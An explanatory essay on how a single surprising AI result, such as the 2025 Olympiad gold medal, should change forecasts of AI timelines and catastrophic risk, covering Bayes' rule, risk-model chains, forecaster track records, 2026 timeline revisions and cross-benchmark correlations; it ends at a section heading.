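# How a surprise in one AI capability should change estimates of catastrophic risk

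## What a capability surprise is and what a risk estimate contains

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are the probabilities people assign to very bad outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Researchers, forecasters and charitable funders publish these estimates, and some funders use them to decide where to give large sums. The estimates change as AI improves. But news about AI usually concerns one ability at a time. It is far from obvious how a single result should change an estimate of catastrophe, and many people decide by intuition.

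The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 is a good example. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get two sittings of four and a half hours to solve six problems by writing full proofs. About 8% of contestants win gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, the company's specialised systems had scored 28, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

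Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, have since announced perfect scores at the July 2026 contest, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The 2025 medal is still the more useful example, because several people had made numerical forecasts about it years ahead, and one of them had written how he would revise his other beliefs if it happened. If someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% the day before the 2025 medal was announced, what should their estimate have been the day after?

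### Surprise against a stated forecast

A capability surprise is an AI result that a stated forecast gave a low probability of happening by that date. The forecast must include a probability and a deadline, since people who are surprised by a result don't reliably remember what they expected beforehand. Defence planners use the phrase differently. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a study for the US naval forces, defines surprise as an event or capability that could affect a mission and "for which preparations are not in place". A weapon that a navy watched an adversary develop for years can meet that definition, even though a forecaster who expected the weapon would have no reason to revise their estimates.

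Early forecasts for the Olympiad were low. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the bet, who is known for his pessimism about advanced AI, said 16%. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave it 2.3% in a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

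Shortly before the contest, however, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for writing formal proofs (*What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, 2025). It gave a 60% chance that at least one general language model, the kind behind chatbots, would solve three problems, which would mean bronze or silver. So by the summer of 2025 an AI gold medal was likely, and the surprise was that a general language model won it.

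That is one of three ways in which a result can beat a forecast, and they bear on different parts of a risk estimate.

- **Earlier than expected.** In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recounts.
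- **Stronger than expected.** The date is fixed and the score comes in above the forecast. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill, the median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.
- **Reached by an unexpected method.** The Olympiad gold belongs here if the forecast dates from 2025, and under "earlier" if it dates from 2022.

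The same surprise can often be described either as a capability arriving earlier than forecast or as one being stronger than forecast. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 94% by September 2026, which was about 60 points above the forecast for 2026 and more than three years ahead of schedule.

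Epoch AI read the few dozen rationales that forecasters had supplied and guessed that some had missed on Cybench because they did not extrapolate existing trends, and others because they expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores for fear of scrutiny over cyberattack capabilities. To the extent that the second reason explains the miss, forecasters misjudged what companies would publish rather than what AI could do, and the miss is not a reason to revise estimates of AI progress.

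How a system achieves a result affects how far the result generalizes. A gold medal won by a system that does nothing but formal proofs is evidence only about formal proofs. OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison reproduces the announcement by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who credited general-purpose training and extra computing time when answering, rather than techniques built for the task. Google's approach was more specialized. Luong and Lockhart mention additional training on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

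Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the results gave people little reason to revise their estimates. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were all rated 25 or below, and both models failed on the sixth, rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI acknowledged a gain in reliability, since the models had a single submission per problem and left no logical gaps. It also said that anyone unaware of the earlier results should update.

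The evidence between the 8% forecast in 2022 and the gold medal in July 2025 came in stages, with a silver-level score in 2024 and contest results in spring 2025. Someone who revised their beliefs at each stage had little left to revise in July. If they then also reacted to the full gap between the 8% forecast and the gold medal, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

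A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, because no one has a sample of worlds in which to count catastrophes and calculate a frequency. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead makes this concrete in the usual way, by treating a probability as the betting odds a person considers fair, meaning that they would be about equally willing to take either side of the bet.

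A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A given that B is true, and it can differ greatly from P(B|A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* gives an example in which 57% of the people in a population who died during 2000 were senior citizens, but only about 8% of senior citizens died. Similarly, even if AI would probably win Olympiad medals when catastrophic AI is near, it doesn't follow that catastrophic AI is probably near when AI wins Olympiad medals.

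Bayes' rule connects the two directions. Its odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it, is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

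Christiano's bet is an example. He put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 at 25%, and wrote that an Olympiad gold might raise this to 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies that he considered the medal twice as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. Since he gave the medal an 8% chance overall, the two probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%.

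A likelihood ratio of 2 has different effects at different starting probabilities. It raises 1% to about 2%, and 90% to about 95%.

The improbability of a result does not determine the size of the update. If a medal had a 2% chance under every hypothesis, it would be very surprising but would not change the relative odds of the hypotheses. Christiano thought the medal would reveal little about several matters, including deep facts about intelligence and whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He did expect it to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning an abrupt rise to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. Timing and abruptness are both inputs to an estimate of catastrophe, but he gave no new probability for catastrophe itself, and deriving one from them requires a risk model as well as Bayes' rule.

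### Risk models

A risk model is an explicit breakdown of a catastrophe into steps or factors, each with its own probability or quantity. These numbers are the model's parameters. The commonest form is a chain, in which the modeller multiplies the probabilities of successive steps:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that someone builds very advanced AI by 2040, a 40% chance that such a system, if built, pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a 25% chance that, if it does, people fail to stop it before it does irreversible harm. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that all three happen. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which informed Beckstead's estimates, has the same structure, with six premises.

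Each factor in a chain has to be conditional on the steps before it. A modeller who estimates the later steps as if the earlier ones were still in doubt will often get too small a product. A chain also describes only one route to disaster, so its product leaves out any others. When one piece of evidence bears on several steps at once, multiplying by hand becomes error-prone, and some modellers instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a probability table for each.

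The other common form suits disasters that can happen repeatedly. The modeller estimates how many events to expect per year and multiplies by the harm of each. If serious cyberattacks of some defined type happen once in fifty years on average and each costs $5 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year. AI could change the frequency, the cost, or both. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast a rate of this kind, though for disease in general and not AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both superforecasters and experts predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. That is about one every four years over the eight-year period.

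### Three quantities that share one name

People use "the risk" to mean at least three different things: the probability of catastrophe by a given date, the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds very advanced AI, and the yearly chance of some defined disaster.

In 2022 Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, estimated the timing and danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately. By AGI he meant AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour. He gave a 20% chance that it would exist by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Given AGI by 2070, he gave a 15% chance of extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control. If that 15% held whatever the arrival date, the chance of AGI arriving by 2043 and ending in such a catastrophe would be 3%, and for arrival by 2100 it would be 9%. *Announcing the Open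 Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) also treated timing and danger as separate questions when inviting essays for another funder.

The choice of which quantity to estimate can change a risk estimate more than any piece of evidence. *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, an essay that combines published estimates into a single model, puts the risk at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, and higher if AGI exists by 2070. These figures differ because of the time period and the assumption about AGI, with no change in the evidence.

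An invented example shows how the early arrival of a capability affects each quantity. Suppose progress in AI is either fast or slow, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance to fast. If progress is fast, very advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 95% chance by 2100. If it is slow, the chances are 5% and 85%. In either case, very advanced AI has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, which would happen soon after it arrives. The forecaster also gives a 2% chance per year to a specific disaster, a cyberattack that blacks out a major city for a day. Now an AI system wins a medal years earlier than expected, which the forecaster judges four times as probable under fast progress as under slow. The odds of fast progress therefore rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

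| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 20% | 50% |
| Very advanced AI by 2040 | 20% | 42.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2040 | 2% | 4.25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8.7% | 9% |
| Catastrophe, given very advanced AI | 10% | 10% |
| City blackout by cyberattack, per year | 2% | 2% |

The risk by 2040 more than doubles, while the risk by 2100 hardly changes, because in this example very advanced AI was already likely to arrive by then. The medal is mostly evidence that the danger will come sooner. Two forecasters with the same evidence and the same model could therefore correctly report that their risk estimate doubled and that it didn't change, if one meant the risk by 2040 and the other meant the risk by 2100.

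The last two rows didn't change because the example assumed they wouldn't, but that assumption may well be false. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which could raise the 10%. If the training that produced the proofs also makes a model better at finding flaws in software, the 2% should rise too. The medal alone isn't enough to establish whether such links exist or how strong they are.

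So a person who held a 5% estimate the day before the announcement first has to say which quantity the 5% was. They then have to say which parameters behind it the result changes, by how much, and how anyone could check. Checking is difficult because nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it. But people can score forecasts of the intermediate parameters, and whether forecasters revise their estimates as they had said they would.

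## What an early arrival says about the pace of progress

When an AI system completes a task years before a forecaster expected, the first estimate to revisit is the pace of progress, meaning how fast AI capabilities in general are advancing. AI may be advancing faster than the forecaster thought, or the task may have been easier. Only the first explanation is a reason to expect other capabilities sooner. Usually both explanations are partly true, and the forecaster has to decide how much of the surprise to attribute to each.

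### Dividing a surprise between pace and difficulty

Suppose that a task's difficulty is the amount of progress it requires, and that AI advances at a steady pace. The arrival time is then difficulty divided by pace, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

log arrival time = log difficulty − log pace

Before the result, the forecaster has a best guess for each term and some uncertainty around it. If the two uncertainties are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, Bayes' rule divides the surprise in proportion to their variances (the squares of the standard deviations):

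share credited to pace = var(pace) / (var(pace) + var(difficulty))

When a capability arrives early, the task may have been easier than the forecaster thought, or AI may be progressing faster. The forecaster should revise the less certain of these two estimates more. Someone who knew exactly how hard the task was could only conclude that AI is progressing faster than they had thought.

If a forecaster expected AI to master a task in 8 years and it does so in 3, the surprise is the natural logarithm of 8/3, or 0.98. Assume that the forecaster's uncertainty, on the same log scale, has a standard deviation of 0.4 for the pace of progress and 0.6 for the difficulty of the task. The 0.4 means that the forecaster would not be shocked to find AI moving 1.5 times as fast as they thought. The variances are 0.16 and 0.36, so pace accounts for 31% of the surprise, or 0.30. This makes the new estimate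 of pace 1.35 times the old one, and a capability that the forecaster expected in 20 years is now expected in about 15.

If the forecaster was surer of the difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same result has a much larger effect.

| | Difficulty uncertain (0.6) | Difficulty well known (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, beforehand, of arrival within 3 years | 9% | 1.4% |
| Share of the surprise credited to pace | 31% | 80% |
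| New estimate of pace, relative to the old | 1.35 times | 2.2 times |
| Capability first expected in 20 years | about 15 years | about 9 years |

Both dates are measured from the original forecast, which was made three years ago, so the remaining wait falls from 17 years to about 12 in one case and 6 in the other.

These central estimates are very uncertain. In the first case, the update moves the range with a two-thirds chance of containing the distant capability's arrival from 10 to 41 years away to 7 to 29 years away. The formula also leaves out any further acceleration, such as from AI speeding up AI research, and it brings every capability closer by the same factor, which is too large a shift if capabilities do not advance together.

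The standard deviation for pace can be estimated from the "time horizon" that METR, a group that tests AI models, uses to track progress. The horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The slowest and fastest of these rates differ by 0.44 on the log scale, so 0.4 is a reasonable standard deviation for pace.

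Comparing forecasts of several tasks over the same period helps to estimate the uncertainty about difficulty, because the tasks share the same pace of progress. Epoch AI published a survey in which 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The ratio of the actual gain to the gain in the median forecast was 1.74 for Cybench, 1.35 for OSWorld (using a computer), 1.06 for RE-Bench (machine learning research), 1.02 for FrontierMath and 0.78 for SWE-bench Verified (fixing software). The typical gain was about 15% larger than forecast, and the five ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.3 on the log scale. Using that figure for difficulty, 64% of the surprise in the example would be attributed to pace.

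This calculation is rough, partly because percentage points are a poor unit of progress. Forecasting an existing benchmark one year ahead is also easier than forecasting an Olympiad medal several years ahead, so 0.3 is probably too low for distant tasks.

A forecaster can sometimes find out which explanation is right by checking AI performance on other tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt described AI systems completing software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated about 20 times. Much of the surprise was therefore that these tasks were easier for AI than he had expected, because a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until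 the tests pass. He thought progress was substantially slower on work that needs judgment. He still attributed some of the surprise to AI progress in general, and raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

### Repeated surprises and selected ones

Several early results are better evidence about pace than one, because mistakes about the difficulty of different tasks tend to cancel out, while a mistake about pace affects every task. If four tasks with independent difficulties all arrive early by the same factor, the variance for difficulty in the formula falls to a quarter of its value. In the first example, the share credited to pace then rises from 31% to 64%, and the estimate for the 20-year capability falls to about 11 years instead of 15.

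Two models from late 2025, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, were well above Greenblatt's expectations. He did not update his views much on that alone, because he reasoned that some models are bound to be large jumps. He updated further when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

But the calculation goes wrong if the forecaster only hears about the tasks that AI achieved early. If twenty tasks were each forecast to be 8 years away, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 for difficulty, and the pace of AI didn't change, the earliest would typically arrive after about 2.6 years, just because some tasks turn out to be easier than they looked. If that task is the one that makes the news, AI will seem to the public to have beaten a forecast by more than five years. A forecaster who knows that a 3-year arrival was the first of twenty has no reason to raise their estimate of pace.

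Capabilities that arrive later than predicted get much less attention than early ones, partly because no particular day marks the delay. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small site that grades prominent forecasts, had settled five predictions by September 2026. Only the Olympiad gold prediction came true on time. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its sample leans towards bold claims and is no better than a list of breakthroughs as a measure of AI progress.

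Greenblatt's 2025 post is a rare example of someone changing an estimate because something didn't happen. He had thought it plausible that by August 2025 a model would complete 8-hour tasks half the time, and none did. Progress that year was faster than the historical rate, but it did not include the very large jump he had considered possible. In the Redwood Research version of the post, he counted this as a reason to lower his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. Someone who would shorten their timelines if such a jump happened has to lengthen them at least a little if it doesn't.

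The best way to avoid selection bias is to write down many predictions beforehand and score all of them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that they had helped write in April 2025. They estimated that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75% with more data. The estimate depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, but over individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

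In the same months, people who had believed AI 2027 had reason to predict slower progress than before, while most superforecasters had reason to predict faster progress.

### How far a miss should shift trust

An early result is also evidence about the forecasters. The best data come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported large disagreements and "minimal convergence" among them. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

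Four of those concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
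| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for trusting the experts over the superforecasters. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally on AI would place 79% of their trust in the experts after the Olympiad result alone. Multiplying all four ratios gives 65 to 1, which would raise the experts' share to more than 98%, but this treats the misses as independent. A single mistake about the pace of AI could have produced all four, so the right figure is much closer to the effect of one miss than of four.

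The experts' advantage did not extend to green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with 0.32 million for the superforecasters. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology.

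Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

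Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the tournament data don't support discounting their views on AI catastrophe for that reason. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on any of the long-run risks. This is only weak evidence against discounting superforecasters' views, though, because many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions do little to distinguish good forecasters of AI from bad ones.

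Epoch AI found something similar in its survey. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. One reason may be that some people with long timelines expect fast progress on benchmarks but think benchmarks are weak evidence of how soon AI will replace human workers.

Forecasters who are accurate about AI capabilities may not be accurate about politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) cites *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. His technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and later act as agents, but most of his political and cultural ones did not. Someone with a risk model should therefore give a forecaster like Kokotajlo extra weight on AI progress, but much less extra weight on whether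 governments will react in time.

### The case for barely moving

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people learn far too much from single events. He reasons that a well-calibrated person already expects dramatic events at some rate, so one more should change their beliefs very little.

Alexander's main example is whether covid escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories, one that laboratory leaks have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade, and the other that the chance is 10%. Overall, they put the chance of such a pandemic in the next decade at about 21%. If they learn that covid was a leak, the probability of the first theory rises to about 76%, and the chance of a laboratory-leak pandemic in the next decade rises to about 27.5%. If they learn that it wasn't,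 the chance falls to about 20%. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so the origin of covid doesn't matter very much.

The arithmetic is right, but the small change depends on the choice of theories. The observation raises the person's confidence in the first theory from 50% to 76%, but their forecast changes little because the two theories make fairly similar predictions. If the second theory gave leaks a 1% chance per decade instead of 10%, the same discovery would raise the forecast from 17% to 32%.

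Alexander himself lists exceptions. A hurricane calls for aid even if nobody changes their estimate of hurricane risk. A dramatic event can remind people to enter years of neglected data into an old model, or expose a flaw in the model itself. Some events seemed so unlikely that a single instance should change people's estimates a great deal; his example is King Charles being a lizardman. Other events aren't draws from a distribution, such as when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity and reveals something lasting about themselves. He considers coordination the most fundamental exception. After a dramatic event, people who already wanted action know that others are ready to join them, even if none of them has learned much about the risk.

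Capability surprises often belong among these exceptions. AI that can win an Olympiad medal this year can normally do so next year as well, whereas a pandemic in one decade doesn't mean the next decade starts with one. The medal result measures how far AI has got, and the pace that produced it will affect what comes next. Alexander's argument applies best to a forecaster who already expected fast progress with occasional large jumps, because one impressive model is roughly what that forecaster would expect in a normal year. Greenblatt treated Opus 4.5 this way.

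### How forecasters revised their timelines in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts by well-known AI researchers and forecasters. During 2025, several of them moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, revised one of her forecasts within two months of making it. On 14 January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Opus 4.6 then came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test such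 a model. The estimate was still below her year-end forecast, but ten months of the year remained and AI agents had also written a compiler and other large programs, so she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

A panel of experts changed its estimates much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the first wave, which asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040 on a scale up to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The answers of 74% stayed within one point, while 15% rose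 by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

The institute also asked when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

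The panel's short-term forecasts may partly explain these late dates. At the start of the survey, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's old long-run trend and is much slower than the pace of 2025. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd, a panel member, had predicted 6 hours. He attributes his own earlier misses largely to the same issue. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older one.

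Surveys of opinion rarely make clear which belief changed, but this is easier to see with an explicit model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has a model that simulates AI progress from parameters such as how time horizons grow and how much AI speeds up research. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

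In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the shift came from a faster estimated pace of progress. Both forecasters had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut that to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also came to see the milestone as easier to reach. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

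The next revision changed the forecasters' methods more than their beliefs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, close to the older method's date, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

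Changing a forecasting model can shift its forecasts more than new evidence about AI does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the previous version of the project's model, reported that modelling improvements had shifted the median forecast for full coding automation by roughly 3–5 years, more than new evidence had.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looking at internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic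 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the simulated histories that did not match the new estimate. The remaining histories gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The date moved later when they also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 since then was slower than in most of the remaining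 histories. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

All the forecasters on the team now think this milestone will probably arrive during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team looked for the reason their model had been so far off but reached no strong conclusions. That makes the February date less reliable, because its calculation relies on a few unusual runs of the same model.

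A direct estimate of pace deserves more weight than a single early task, because misjudging the difficulty of one task affects it much less. METR's 95% interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the log scale. Under the formula, a forecaster whose uncertainty about pace was 0.4, as in the earlier example, would attribute 86% of the gap to pace. But the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of method, and reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also covers only one company. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times, which is arguably the better number for a forecast about AI in general.

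## How far one capability is evidence about others

Risk models depend on particular abilities, such as AI research, hacking, biology, persuasion and working unsupervised for long periods. The surprise is usually in some other ability. For example, an AI system might win a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, but risk models don't include contest mathematics. To use the medal in a risk model, a forecaster has to know how closely mathematical ability correlates with the abilities in the model.

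### The correlation rule

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If a forecaster's uncertainty about two capabilities, A and B, is roughly bell-shaped, a surprise in A should change their forecast of B as follows:

expected shift in B = correlation × surprise in A

Both are in standard units, where one unit is one standard deviation of the forecaster's earlier uncertainty about that capability.

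Suppose AI does 2 units better at mathematics than the forecaster's central guess, a result they had given about a 2% chance. They had also given a 5% chance to a hacking milestone, which puts it 1.64 units above their central guess for hacking. How much the mathematics result should change that 5% depends heavily on the correlation between the two capabilities.

| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 |
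|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in hacking | 1.6 units | 0.6 units |
| Remaining uncertainty about hacking | 0.6 units | 0.95 units |
| Chance of the hacking milestone (5% before) | 47% | 14% |

The fraction of the original uncertainty that remains is the square root of 1 minus the squared correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, uncertainty shrinks by only about 5%, so the forecaster knows little more about hacking than before.

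Part of any such correlation comes from the shared pace of AI progress. If two capabilities have nothing else in common and their difficulties are equally uncertain, the correlation between their log arrival times equals the share of a surprise credited to pace. That share was 31% or 80% in the earlier examples. Capabilities that draw on the same skills should be more correlated than pace alone would make them.

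### Evidence for a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe these correlations, not simply the number of things a person can do. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

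Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and found that the rankings were strongly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore typically predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

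Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A second, much weaker component combined strength at multi-step computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the title.

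The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, because the first component is strong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The more a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. The index can therefore convert a surprising score on one benchmark into expected scores on the others. But its units are partly a product of the statistical model, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues. It draws a comparison with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 needn't be the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

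The general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI labels "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. If the contingent one is right, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. A surprise in mathematics would be strong evidence about hacking ability under the deep explanation, but under the contingent one it might only mean that a company had spent more on mathematics.

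Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but not conclusive, because training on such data might itself generalise well.

### Why surprises are less correlated than scores

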